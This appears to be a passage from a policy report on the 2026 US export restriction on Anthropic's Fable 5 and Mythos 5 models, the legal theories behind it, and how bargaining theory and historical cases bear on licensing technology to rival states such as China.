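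Those are the company's own tests, and it had a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, examined the safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. But even if this bypass was harmless, officials could reasonably have worried about the next one. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and it considered the model too dangerous to release without the safeguards.

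Some people suspected retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated Lutnick's letter and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and had wanted to make a public example of the company, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). Her ruling concerned a different department and measure, so it makes the suspicion about Lutnick more plausible but doesn't prove it. The Commerce Department's readiness to lift the restriction within three weeks is evidence against retaliation.

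*The Anthropic episode*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a simpler explanation for why concern about safeguards led to a ban on foreigners. Export law was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and it works by restricting foreigners.

### Whether a prompt is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will serve military intelligence in certain countries,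 including China and Russia.

The department has sent is-informed letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Those letters deal with goods that cross a border to a known country, but Lutnick's letter covered every country, and in most cases no copy of the model was sent anywhere.

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, only text crosses the border. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the last on cloud software, BIS treated remote access as outside the export rules when the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and all three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

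Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to foreign nationals inside the United States. The deemed-export rule applies only if there is a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. On this view, the department had no authority over a foreign student in Boston who asked the model for help with an essay.

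The department's legal basis was clearest for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them access probably does release technology. But Rozenshtein warned that restricting them might keep out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees for Mythos 5 on 26 June, so this restriction was one of the first he lifted, despite its legal basis.

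In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

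### The government's best case

Kessler has an argument on procedure because Section 4817 allows interim controls, which would be of little use in an emergency if the department had to finish a long review first. But an interim measure normally leads to a permanent one that goes through the full process, and the department lifted this restriction without proposing a rule.

The worldwide scope is also easier to defend than it looks. A Chinese intelligence service that wanted to use Mythos 5 would be unlikely to register from Beijing under its own name. It could open an account in Germany or rent one from a company in Singapore. Anthropic itself has complained about fraudulent accounts that use much the same tactic, so the government could argue that a licence requirement limited to China would miss most of the people it was meant to stop. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities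 give the fear of military-intelligence use a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

The government could argue that Anthropic exports the model's answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. BIS already controls some intrusion software, so an answer that explains how to build it might itself be controlled technology, and a user who reads the answer has plainly received it. Rozenshtein considers this theory arguable. It would let the department require licenses for dangerous answers without claiming that every conversation is an export.

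However, Fable 5's safeguards already blocked such answers, so under this theory a ban on all foreign use makes sense only if the safeguards did not work. Rozenshtein also wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. As the Harvard essay points out, Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves, and he did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled item that they would help to build.

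The government could also argue from distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. If a rival can copy much of a model this way, giving it access has some of the same effect as giving it the weights. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from its object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. The comparison has limits, because distillation can be automated and repeated across thousands of accounts. But a few answers reveal little of the model, so the distillation argument supports limiting bulk use much better than banning a single question.

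The government might have had more authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which it uses for sanctions. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the government from using the act to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers may qualify.

Together, the arguments give the department a strong claim to license access to the weights, a plausible claim to license answers that help with attacks, and a weak claim to license all use of a model by all foreigners.

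### A lawsuit that ended too soon

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company said that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because competitors would make progress while its engineers waited, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

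Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that the company had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers are informational materials. Legion's best argument was probably that the department had exceeded its powers, because the law largely exempts BIS from the usual test for arbitrary decisions.

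*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion had dropped its claims by 7 July, days after news of the government's reversal, so the court never had to decide. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also do better that way, and this may be right for a single company, since 18 days is quicker than most lawsuits. But if every developer negotiates, no court will rule on whether the department had the authority, and the department can use the same threat against the next developer.

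Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. Critics of the directive treat the bill as evidence that BIS does not yet have the power to license remote access. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. The debate in January was largely about Chinese companies renting advanced chips through the cloud, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Even with the new power, BIS would have to show that a particular model is an item under the EAR and decide which users need a licence.

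### The voluntary route

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which instead lets developers give the government access to an advanced model before they release it. Officials then have up to 30 days to examine the model's cyber capabilities and other security risks. According to HSF Kramer, the order expressly creates no compulsory licence or permit. Sacks had pushed to keep licensing out because he thought it would let the largest laboratories shape the rules to suit themselves.

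OpenAI took this route with GPT-5.6. It showed the model to the government first and, at the government's request, limited the initial release on 26 June to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company as saying that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Wingrove and Metz report that the government approved them. The difference matters because approving each customer would be close to licensing access. OpenAI described the arrangement as a "short-term step" before a broader release in the following weeks, and said that such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

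The staged release of GPT-5.6 caused much less disruption than the directive, because customers did not yet depend on the model and nobody had to sort existing users by nationality. It also gave defenders some time with the model before the public got it. But a staged release only postpones the question of whether a rival state may have access. After the limited period, a Chinese user's access depends on the company's own rules and how well it enforces them.

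The voluntary route also offers a developer little protection. Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5 before release and still received the letter three days after release. The government had not yet published its procedures or defined the models the order covers, so Anthropic could not have known what would satisfy the government. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary if a company that declines it risks a sudden export restriction.

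To get the restriction lifted, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, set aside computing power for government testing and help draft a common industry standard. These promises resemble licence conditions, but they have no published compliance test or expiry date.

### What a workable licence would have needed

The department could have begun by publishing a threshold, so that developers knew in advance which models needed a licence. The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations is easy to check but would not have helped here. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so any test based on training would treat them alike, although only one refused to help with most cyber tasks. A useful threshold would have to measure what a user can get from the model with its safeguards in place.

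Such a threshold could include a scale that Anthropic has proposed for judging bypasses. It would score how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack would then take and how easily others could find the method. By the company's account, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on added ability. Another evaluator might disagree, so the department would have to say who does the scoring. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical parameters matter, it could put them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. All developers would then face the same test.

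Anthropic also needed more notice. An ordinary applicant gets 20 days to answer an intended refusal. That is too long if someone is using a model to attack hospitals, but 90 minutes left Anthropic with little choice but to switch everything off. The department could have issued a short emergency order that stopped only security-related work while it examined the evidence. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might have done the same with all security-related requests within days. However, this approach relies on filters to recognise those requests, and officials distrusted the filters.

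The department would have done better to verify organisations than individual users. The Diffusion Rule's exception for model weights depended on where a company is based, which a provider can check more easily than the nationality of every user. A Canadian hospital that wanted Mythos 5 to test its own network could prove its identity, name the systems it would test and take responsibility for its staff. The approved list of 26 June worked roughly like this, though only for American organisations. Individual users of Fable 5 could have kept access to most functions without showing a passport, with checks only for those who asked for the riskiest ones.

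The letter should have included exemptions from the start. Anthropic's foreign engineers waited two weeks for theirs, though some of them may have been able to help repair the safeguards. Companies that defend power grids and banks also lost the model while officials decided whom to trust. Axios reported that the withdrawal weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. An exemption for vetted defenders would have preserved more access to dangerous capabilities, but for people the provider could identify and monitor.

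Finally, Anthropic and its customers needed a way to appeal. The House members asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction, how long that would take and who would decide. Lutnick's letter of 12 June set out how to apply for a licence but kept the restriction in force "until further notice". If the order had expired after a month unless the department renewed it and published its reasons, the government would have had to justify keeping it. A reviewer outside the department would also need the power to finish a case after the order ends. Otherwise, the government could avoid a ruling by lifting the order, and a customer in Legion's position would have to start again the next time.

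## Negotiating terms with a rival government

Anthropic settled its dispute with the Commerce Department by making promises, and the department could restrict its models again if the company broke them. A rival government is harder to hold to its word because no court can force it to honor the deal, and the technology it receives may leave it with less to fear from breaking the agreement.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let a company give a rival state an AI system that designs medicines but also has military uses. The government expects to lose future bargaining strength worth 20 arbitrary units, because the rival will depend on it less. The rival expects to gain 32, mostly from treating patients. These numbers are invented. Any compensation worth between 20 and 32 makes both sides better off, and at 26 each gains 6. The rival could pay money, cut tariffs, or ease export licensing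 for a mineral that the first country's factories need. The deal can easily fail even with such a wide range of acceptable terms.

### What the buyer cannot see

One difficulty in negotiating is that the rival doesn't know what it is buying. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that information's "value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has got it for nothing. A rival that has read a formula can't give it back as it could a car after a test drive.

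Arrow saw that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps property rights in the use of the information, because the buyer then has to pay to use it even after seeing it. But he didn't think any law could protect information completely. Using it in production tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Protection is probably weaker still between rival states, since the seller might have to sue in the buyer's courts.

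Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect the information might judge its value by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose the rival thinks the system is equally likely to work as claimed, which is worth 32, or to work badly, which is worth 8. It will pay at most the average, 20. The owner knows that the system works and needs at least 20, so neither side would gain from a sale. If the rival were 75 per cent confident that the system works, it would pay up to 26. Pressing for a sale may not raise its confidence much, because the owner of a bad system would have little to lose by selling and would be just as eager.

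A rival can partly judge an AI system's value without receiving the weights. The owner can give it a few weeks of API access to try the system on its own problems, and published evaluations such as AISI's also help. However, a long trial gives the rival time to distill the system into its own model, and a short one may miss much of the system's value. The rival is also unlikely to test the system on military problems if the owner can read its queries.

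### When the transfer weakens the seller

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value. Some settlement should always exist that both would prefer to war, but he gives two main reasons why rational governments may not reach it. They may have private information about their own strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

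The commitment problem can arise even when each side understands the other's intentions perfectly. If the thing transferred is a source of power, the recipient can use it to demand more later and can't credibly promise not to. Fearon gives the example of Finland in 1939, when the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

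Fearon also works out how large a shift in power is too large. Let p₁ be the rival's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance from the next period onwards. Let c be the cost of war to the state that is losing ground, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one. The declining state does better to fight now if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

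This holds even if the rival gives up everything in dispute for the current period. Suppose δ = 0.9 and c = 5, where 1 is the value of holding everything in dispute for one period. The right-hand side is then 0.05. If the rival's chance of winning rises from 40 to 45 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.005 and the states can settle. If it rises instead to 60 per cent, the left-hand side is 0.14, and nothing the rival can concede today is enough. It would have to promise restraint later, when it would no longer have a reason to keep that promise.

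An owner facing this problem would normally refuse a licence, because it loses much less by refusing than by fighting. It would then give up a deal that could have benefited both sides.

In the example, suppose the two governments agree on a price of 26, but the rival can pay only 12 at first and promises 14 later. Once it has the system, it can stop paying. It would then have gained 32 and paid 12, for a net gain of 20, while the owner would have lost 20 and received 12, for a net loss of 8.

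Unlike most loans, the transfer weakens the creditor's power to collect. Before the transfer, the owner might have been able to threaten trade restrictions that would cost the rival 15, more than the 14 still due. Afterwards the rival depends on the owner less, so the same restrictions might cost it only 10, and accepting them would be cheaper than paying. Demanding the full 26 in advance only reverses the risk, since the owner could keep the money and deliver nothing or a worse version.

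### Stages, escrow and continuing service

The owner can reduce the risk by delivering the system in parts. Fearon's draft paper *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where each division changes the odds in a future war. If small transfers change the odds only a little, the states always find a division that both prefer to war. If one transfer makes the odds jump, as when a state gains land on the far side of a river or mountain range, bargaining can break down. Powell (2006) likewise finds that several kinds of commitment problem all involve large, rapid shifts in power.

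Suppose the owner divides the system into ten equal parts. Each part costs the owner 2, is worth 3.2 to the rival and sells for 2.6, payable on delivery. If the rival keeps the first part without paying, it saves 2.6 but loses a profit of 0.6 on each of the nine remaining parts, or 5.4 in total, so it pays. With only four parts, the price of each is 6.5 and the profit on the remaining three is 4.5, so the rival would do better to keep the first part without paying.

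The last part is harder to protect because nothing comes after it. The rival can keep the tenth part and save 2.6 by not paying for it. An owner who expects this will not deliver the tenth part, which makes the ninth the last, and if both sides think far enough ahead, the whole deal fails. Continuing service can prevent this. If the rival will need updates, repairs or fresh laboratory data after the final delivery, and their value to it exceeds what it pays for them by more than 2.6, it has a reason to make the last payment. Service gives less protection for a system that works well for years without it, as a set of model weights might.

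In escrow, a neutral party holds the payment and releases it when the seller delivers. If the escrow holder has the full 26 from the start, the rival cannot stop paying and the owner cannot take the money without delivering. Someone still has to confirm that the system works, so Arrow's problem returns unless both sides trust a tester not to copy the system. Escrow also works only for things that someone can hold, such as money or weights on a guarded machine, and not for a promise to keep tariffs low for ten years.

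Some technology can only be divided into unequal parts. In the outbreak example, suppose the owner loses 2 by sharing each of the doses, the designs and API access, but 14 by sharing the weights. Most of the danger then comes from sharing the weights, so the best deal may stop at API access.

Fearon's draft is also a warning for an owner who relies on stages. In his model, each small concession is better than fighting at the time, but the concessions can continue until one side has almost nothing left. This happens when a little extra territory greatly improves the odds of winning. A licensing officer should therefore add up all the planned deliveries before approving the first, because each request will look modest on its own.

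Refusing to share any technology can also shift power if the owner's systems keep improving. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack, and that European powers once offered each other territory as "compensation" for this purpose. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his theory to AI and argues that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. If so, a leading state might be safer sharing some of its technology. But this is a reason to share technology that affects the balance of power, which is the hardest kind to license. A medical tool would probably do little to reassure a frightened rival.

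### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect and license the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the control system was working and penalties for violations were in place. Under the proposal, no country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

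Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out most of the controls separately.

Each government wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. If the Americans had then delayed disarming, the Soviet Union could not have taken back the knowledge of where its factories were. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check for a hidden Soviet programme.

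Baruch offered to proceed in stages, with the United States giving up control and information as the authority took over. But he set no dates, and the United States would give up its bombs only late in the sequence. The authority could have acted like an escrow holder if both sides had thought it neutral, but the Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to dominate it, and without a veto it could not have blocked their decisions. The commission endorsed the American approach at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

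A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained much of the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A government that expects to have its own version of a technology within a few years has little reason to concede much in exchange for a rival's promise, however carefully the rival divides it into stages.

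### Sabin's polio vaccine

A decade later the two countries managed a medical transfer with far less bargaining. The American virologist Albert Sabin had developed an oral polio vaccine from weakened live viruses, but he struggled to arrange a mass trial at home because so many American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had growing polio outbreaks and needed a vaccine that was cheap and easy to give. Soviet virologists, including Mikhail Chumakov, visited the United States in 1956, and Sabin travelled to the Soviet Union later that year and then sent his virus strains to the Soviet virologists. In 1959 Soviet health workers gave the vaccine to more than 10 million people.

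Sabin had no way to take the strains back. They could reproduce, so Soviet laboratories could make as much vaccine as they wanted, much as someone with a model's weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow. But a weakened poliovirus added almost nothing to Soviet military power, so the owner lost little by sharing it and almost any benefit in return was enough. Sabin wanted results from a large trial, which the Soviet government wanted to run anyway.

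The harder problem was whether Americans could believe those results. Many Western scientists distrusted Soviet data, and the World Health Organization sent Dorothy Horstmann, a Yale virologist, to examine the trials in 1959. Her favourable report helped persuade them. The United States began to license the vaccine in 1961.

The polio trials are a good precedent for sending a rival a finished medicine or a strain to make it from, but a weaker one for sending a tool that designs medicines, because the tool might also help to design something harmful. Much of the work in the trials was done by scientists who had met and trusted one another and had their governments' permission. It is uncertain whether officials bargaining over a price would have done as well.

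### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan's offer to share missile defence was much less believable. His Strategic Defense Initiative was a programme to develop a shield against ballistic missiles. In July 1986 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposing a treaty under which either side, before deploying a shield after 1991, would have to offer a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks failed, that side could deploy anyway after giving six months' notice.

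Reagan repeated the offer to share when they met in Reykjavik that October. According to the American notes of the conversation, Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously, because the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment or even milking machines with his country.

Gorbachev could not value the missile shield because nobody had built it. He would also have had to accept American development work immediately and wait years for his share. By then, the United States would have had a working shield and less reason to care whether he was satisfied. He could not check a promise about the 1990s, so he judged it by what American officials would license in 1986. Licensing milking machines to the Soviet Union would have been better evidence of good faith than another assurance about missile defence.

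Disbelief was only part of the reason the summit failed. Gorbachev insisted on confining work on the shield to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. Gorbachev might have opposed the programme even if he had trusted the offer. In December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty that required both sides to destroy their intermediate-range missiles over three years, with inspectors on site, so neither had to rely for long on an untested promise.

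### The request for Mythos

The Chinese request for Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 came through unofficial channels. At a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access, and they refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times report, adds that the news alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

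That is the officials' inference, and a think tank could have had its own reasons to ask. But an unofficial meeting would be a sensible place for a government to make such a request, because a refusal would do it little harm and it could deny having asked. An unofficial request also reveals less about the government's position than a formal one would. Asking for Mythos suggests that China had nothing as good, although a government with an equivalent might ask anyway, to hide that fact or to compare the two. Whether China had an equivalent is the kind of private information that Fearon had in mind.

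Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, and Chinese banks presumably have as much reason to worry about such flaws as American ones. But the model can't distinguish a bank's security team from an intelligence service using the team's account. Anthropic, a private company, was making a choice about a rival state that governments usually make, and it was apparently free to do so because this was two months before Lutnick's letter.

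Instead of offering access to the model, Anthropic could in principle have run it on Chinese banking software and sent the banks a list of flaws to fix. But the banks would have had to show their code to an American company, which would have known about each flaw before they had fixed it. Open-source software that both countries use would be an easier place to start, because the code is already public and a repair protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic would still have to give defenders time to install the repairs before it published details of the flaws.

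### The price of an H200

The US terms for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China are a real example of a price with conditions. Chip sales matter here because a rival with enough advanced chips can train its own medical and control systems instead of licensing someone else's. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The United States issued the rule five weeks later, in January 2026.

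BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets two technical limits. A chip's total processing performance, a score that combines its speed with the size of the numbers it handles, must be below 21,000. It must also exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS judges applications for chips below both limits case by case, provided that the chips were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

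- **Supply:** Sales must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity needed for chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American customers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test each shipment there before export, though it may test a sample of the chips.
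- **Customers:** The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent prohibited organisations from using the chips over a network.
- **Remote users:** The applicant must give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies have their headquarters there.

BIS's summary of these conditions does not mention the 25 per cent fee. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the government raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds alongside the rule. Chips made abroad must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can presumably collect the money then. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which would explain why the government didn't charge the fee when the chips left the country.

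These terms avoid late payment because the government can collect its share before the chips leave. The cap on shipments also limits how much computing power China gains from the sales. If American customers had received 200,000 H200s, for example, China and Macau could receive no more than 100,000. But the fee depends on the value of the chips rather than the bargaining strength the United States gives up, so the government collects the same amount whether a chip is used to train a weapons-design model or to analyze X-rays.

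China has not bought many H200 chips. BIS expected the rule to bring about 100 more licence applications a year. David Sacks was already saying in January that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips, but gave no number, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China was probably many years behind, an assessment that suits an administration defending its restrictions.

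One explanation is that the US government sees a benefit where the Chinese government sees a cost. In BIS's press release, Jeffrey Kessler argued that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". To Chinese officials, that probably means deeper dependence on a supplier that can cut them off. In the invented example, if the rival counts this dependence as a cost of 15, the system is worth only 17 to it. The owner needs 20, so no price suits both. The conditions may also deter buyers. A Chinese data centre would have to let the exporter name the centre's Chinese customers to the US government, and some of those customers might not accept this.

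### What the two presidents agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the Americans raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". In 2026 the two governments made some progress on safety but very little on access.

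Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May and at the White House in September, when they agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the planned talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again the following week in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.

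| Subject | Position after the Shenzhen meeting | What the other side would receive |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious AI incidents** | Both sides agreed to set up a direct warning channel. | News of an accident or attack, and perhaps of the weakness behind it |
| **Testing before release** | Bessent expected an exchange of methods. | Knowledge of how to find dangerous abilities in a model |
| **Military decisions** | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved, according to Bessent. | A promise, but no technology |
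| **Advanced chips** | The H200 remained the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. | No new access |
| **Advanced American models** | The governments announced no agreement. | No new access |

The agreements on safety were easier to reach because they move little power from one side to the other. They also discourage some cheating, since a government that hides its own incidents can't count on warnings about the other's. But Arrow's problem still applies to them. A useful warning may have to describe a weakness before the sender has fixed it, and a good test for dangerous abilities may also teach the other side how to draw those abilities out of a model. Each government will probably be tempted to share only methods it thinks the other already has.

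The military agreement is vague. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower. A drone that chose its own target during an operation approved by a general would violate the first but perhaps not the second. Both descriptions come from the American side, so they don't show what Xi thinks he agreed to.

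Bessent made clear that the safety talks did not extend to technology. He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 16 November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. The presidents had earlier agreed to set up a Board of Trade to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, limited to goods that neither side considers sensitive.

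This gives Chinese officials much the same reason for doubt that Gorbachev had. If an American negotiator offered to share medical AI in return for inspections or easier mineral licences, Chinese officials could compare the offer with the latest chip restrictions. A licence for something small and useful, such as a shipment of medicine or a few cytometers for named hospitals, would be more convincing. It would also let American officials see whether China kept to the conditions, at little risk if it didn't.

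The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump's Doral resort in Miami (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump told Fox News in early December that Xi would attend and that the two would meet there (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year. American officials appear to have been preparing for a meeting there since at least the summer. Sources quoted in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) said that Washington had stripped down the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to talk.

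## Chinese export licences and the TikTok algorithm

China also licenses exports of its own technology, some of which the United States wants. Trade talks between the two governments have covered two exports that China controls, the algorithm that picks videos for TikTok's roughly 200 million American users and a group of minerals that American factories need for chips and military equipment.

### Two licensing systems

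China's commerce ministry runs two separate export licensing systems. The first is based on the Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020 and works much like the EAR. It covers dual-use, military and nuclear items, and officials consider who will use an item and for what. Providing a controlled item to a foreigner counts as an export even if the item never leaves China. The law also lets China take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm Chinese interests. The minerals are licensed under this system, and the ministry has 45 working days to decide on an application.

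The other system is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which dates from 2001. It is based on the Foreign Trade Law and is not part of the dual-use regime, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They may export other technologies if they register the contract, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*.

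Under China's Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export, a company must apply twice for a licence to export a restricted technology. It first applies for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to decide. The company may not begin substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer or sign a contract until it has the letter. It then submits the signed contract, and officials have 15 working days to grant or refuse the licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence.

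American companies usually negotiate first and apply for an export licence afterwards. In China, the government has a say before negotiations start, so a buyer who receives a serious offer for a restricted technology can assume that officials have already approved its export in principle, provided the seller is following the rules.

### What the catalogue covers

The version in force dates from July 2025. The table shows its main AI and medical entries, as translated in *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

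| Entry | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Information processing (086501X)** | Restricted | Personalised recommendation: learning users' preferences, modelling content and matching the two. Also AI interfaces and speech technology for Chinese and minority languages |
| **Information countermeasures (206404X)** | Restricted | Finding software vulnerabilities, and compiling and injecting malicious code |
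| **Human cell cloning and gene editing (237301J)** | Prohibited | Editing eggs, sperm or embryonic cells in ways that are ethically controversial and could do great harm |
| **Biotechnology-based drugs (082702X)** | Restricted | Microbe and virus strains for vaccines, and hazardous strains |
| **Tissue-engineered medical devices (082704X)** | Restricted | Isolating and growing cells, growth media, scaffolds and preservation |

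The gene-editing entry is narrower than its title. For example, it does not mention treatments that edit an adult patient's blood cells. China added the entry in December 2023, in a revision that also lifted controls on technology for making medical diagnostic equipment, according to Covington's *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export* (2023). Some entries seem to protect national heritage more than national security, such as the ban on exporting information about the key acupuncture points for anaesthesia in skull surgery.

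The entry on recommendation has no numerical threshold, although the same list restricts machine translation from Chinese only if it scores above 4.5 out of 5 on a quality test. The entry might therefore cover a small shop's software for suggesting products as well as TikTok's algorithm. This vagueness gives Chinese officials more room to decide case by case than BIS has, because BIS's practice is to list specific parameters.

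China has separate regulations on human genetic resources. Foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China or send it abroad. They must work with a Chinese partner and usually need government approval. A Chinese organisation that gives genetic data to a foreign one must report the transfer and deposit a backup copy. Since 2023, some transfers have also needed a security review, including those with sequencing data on more than 500 people.

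The United States has a comparable rule. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has prohibited most transfers to China of genomic data on more than 100 Americans. A joint project to train a medical model on patients from both countries could break both rules, even if neither government restricted the model itself.

### Why Washington feared a video feed

TikTok's algorithm uses what a person has watched, liked and skipped to predict which videos will hold their attention. Whoever runs it could make a subject slightly more or less common in millions of feeds without removing any videos. Viewers would be unlikely to notice, because every feed is different.

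ByteDance, the Beijing company that owned TikTok, was subject to Chinese laws that require it to assist the government's intelligence work. The journalist Charlie Savage reported that supporters of a 2024 American law to force TikTok's sale feared China could collect data on Americans or use the algorithm to manipulate public opinion.

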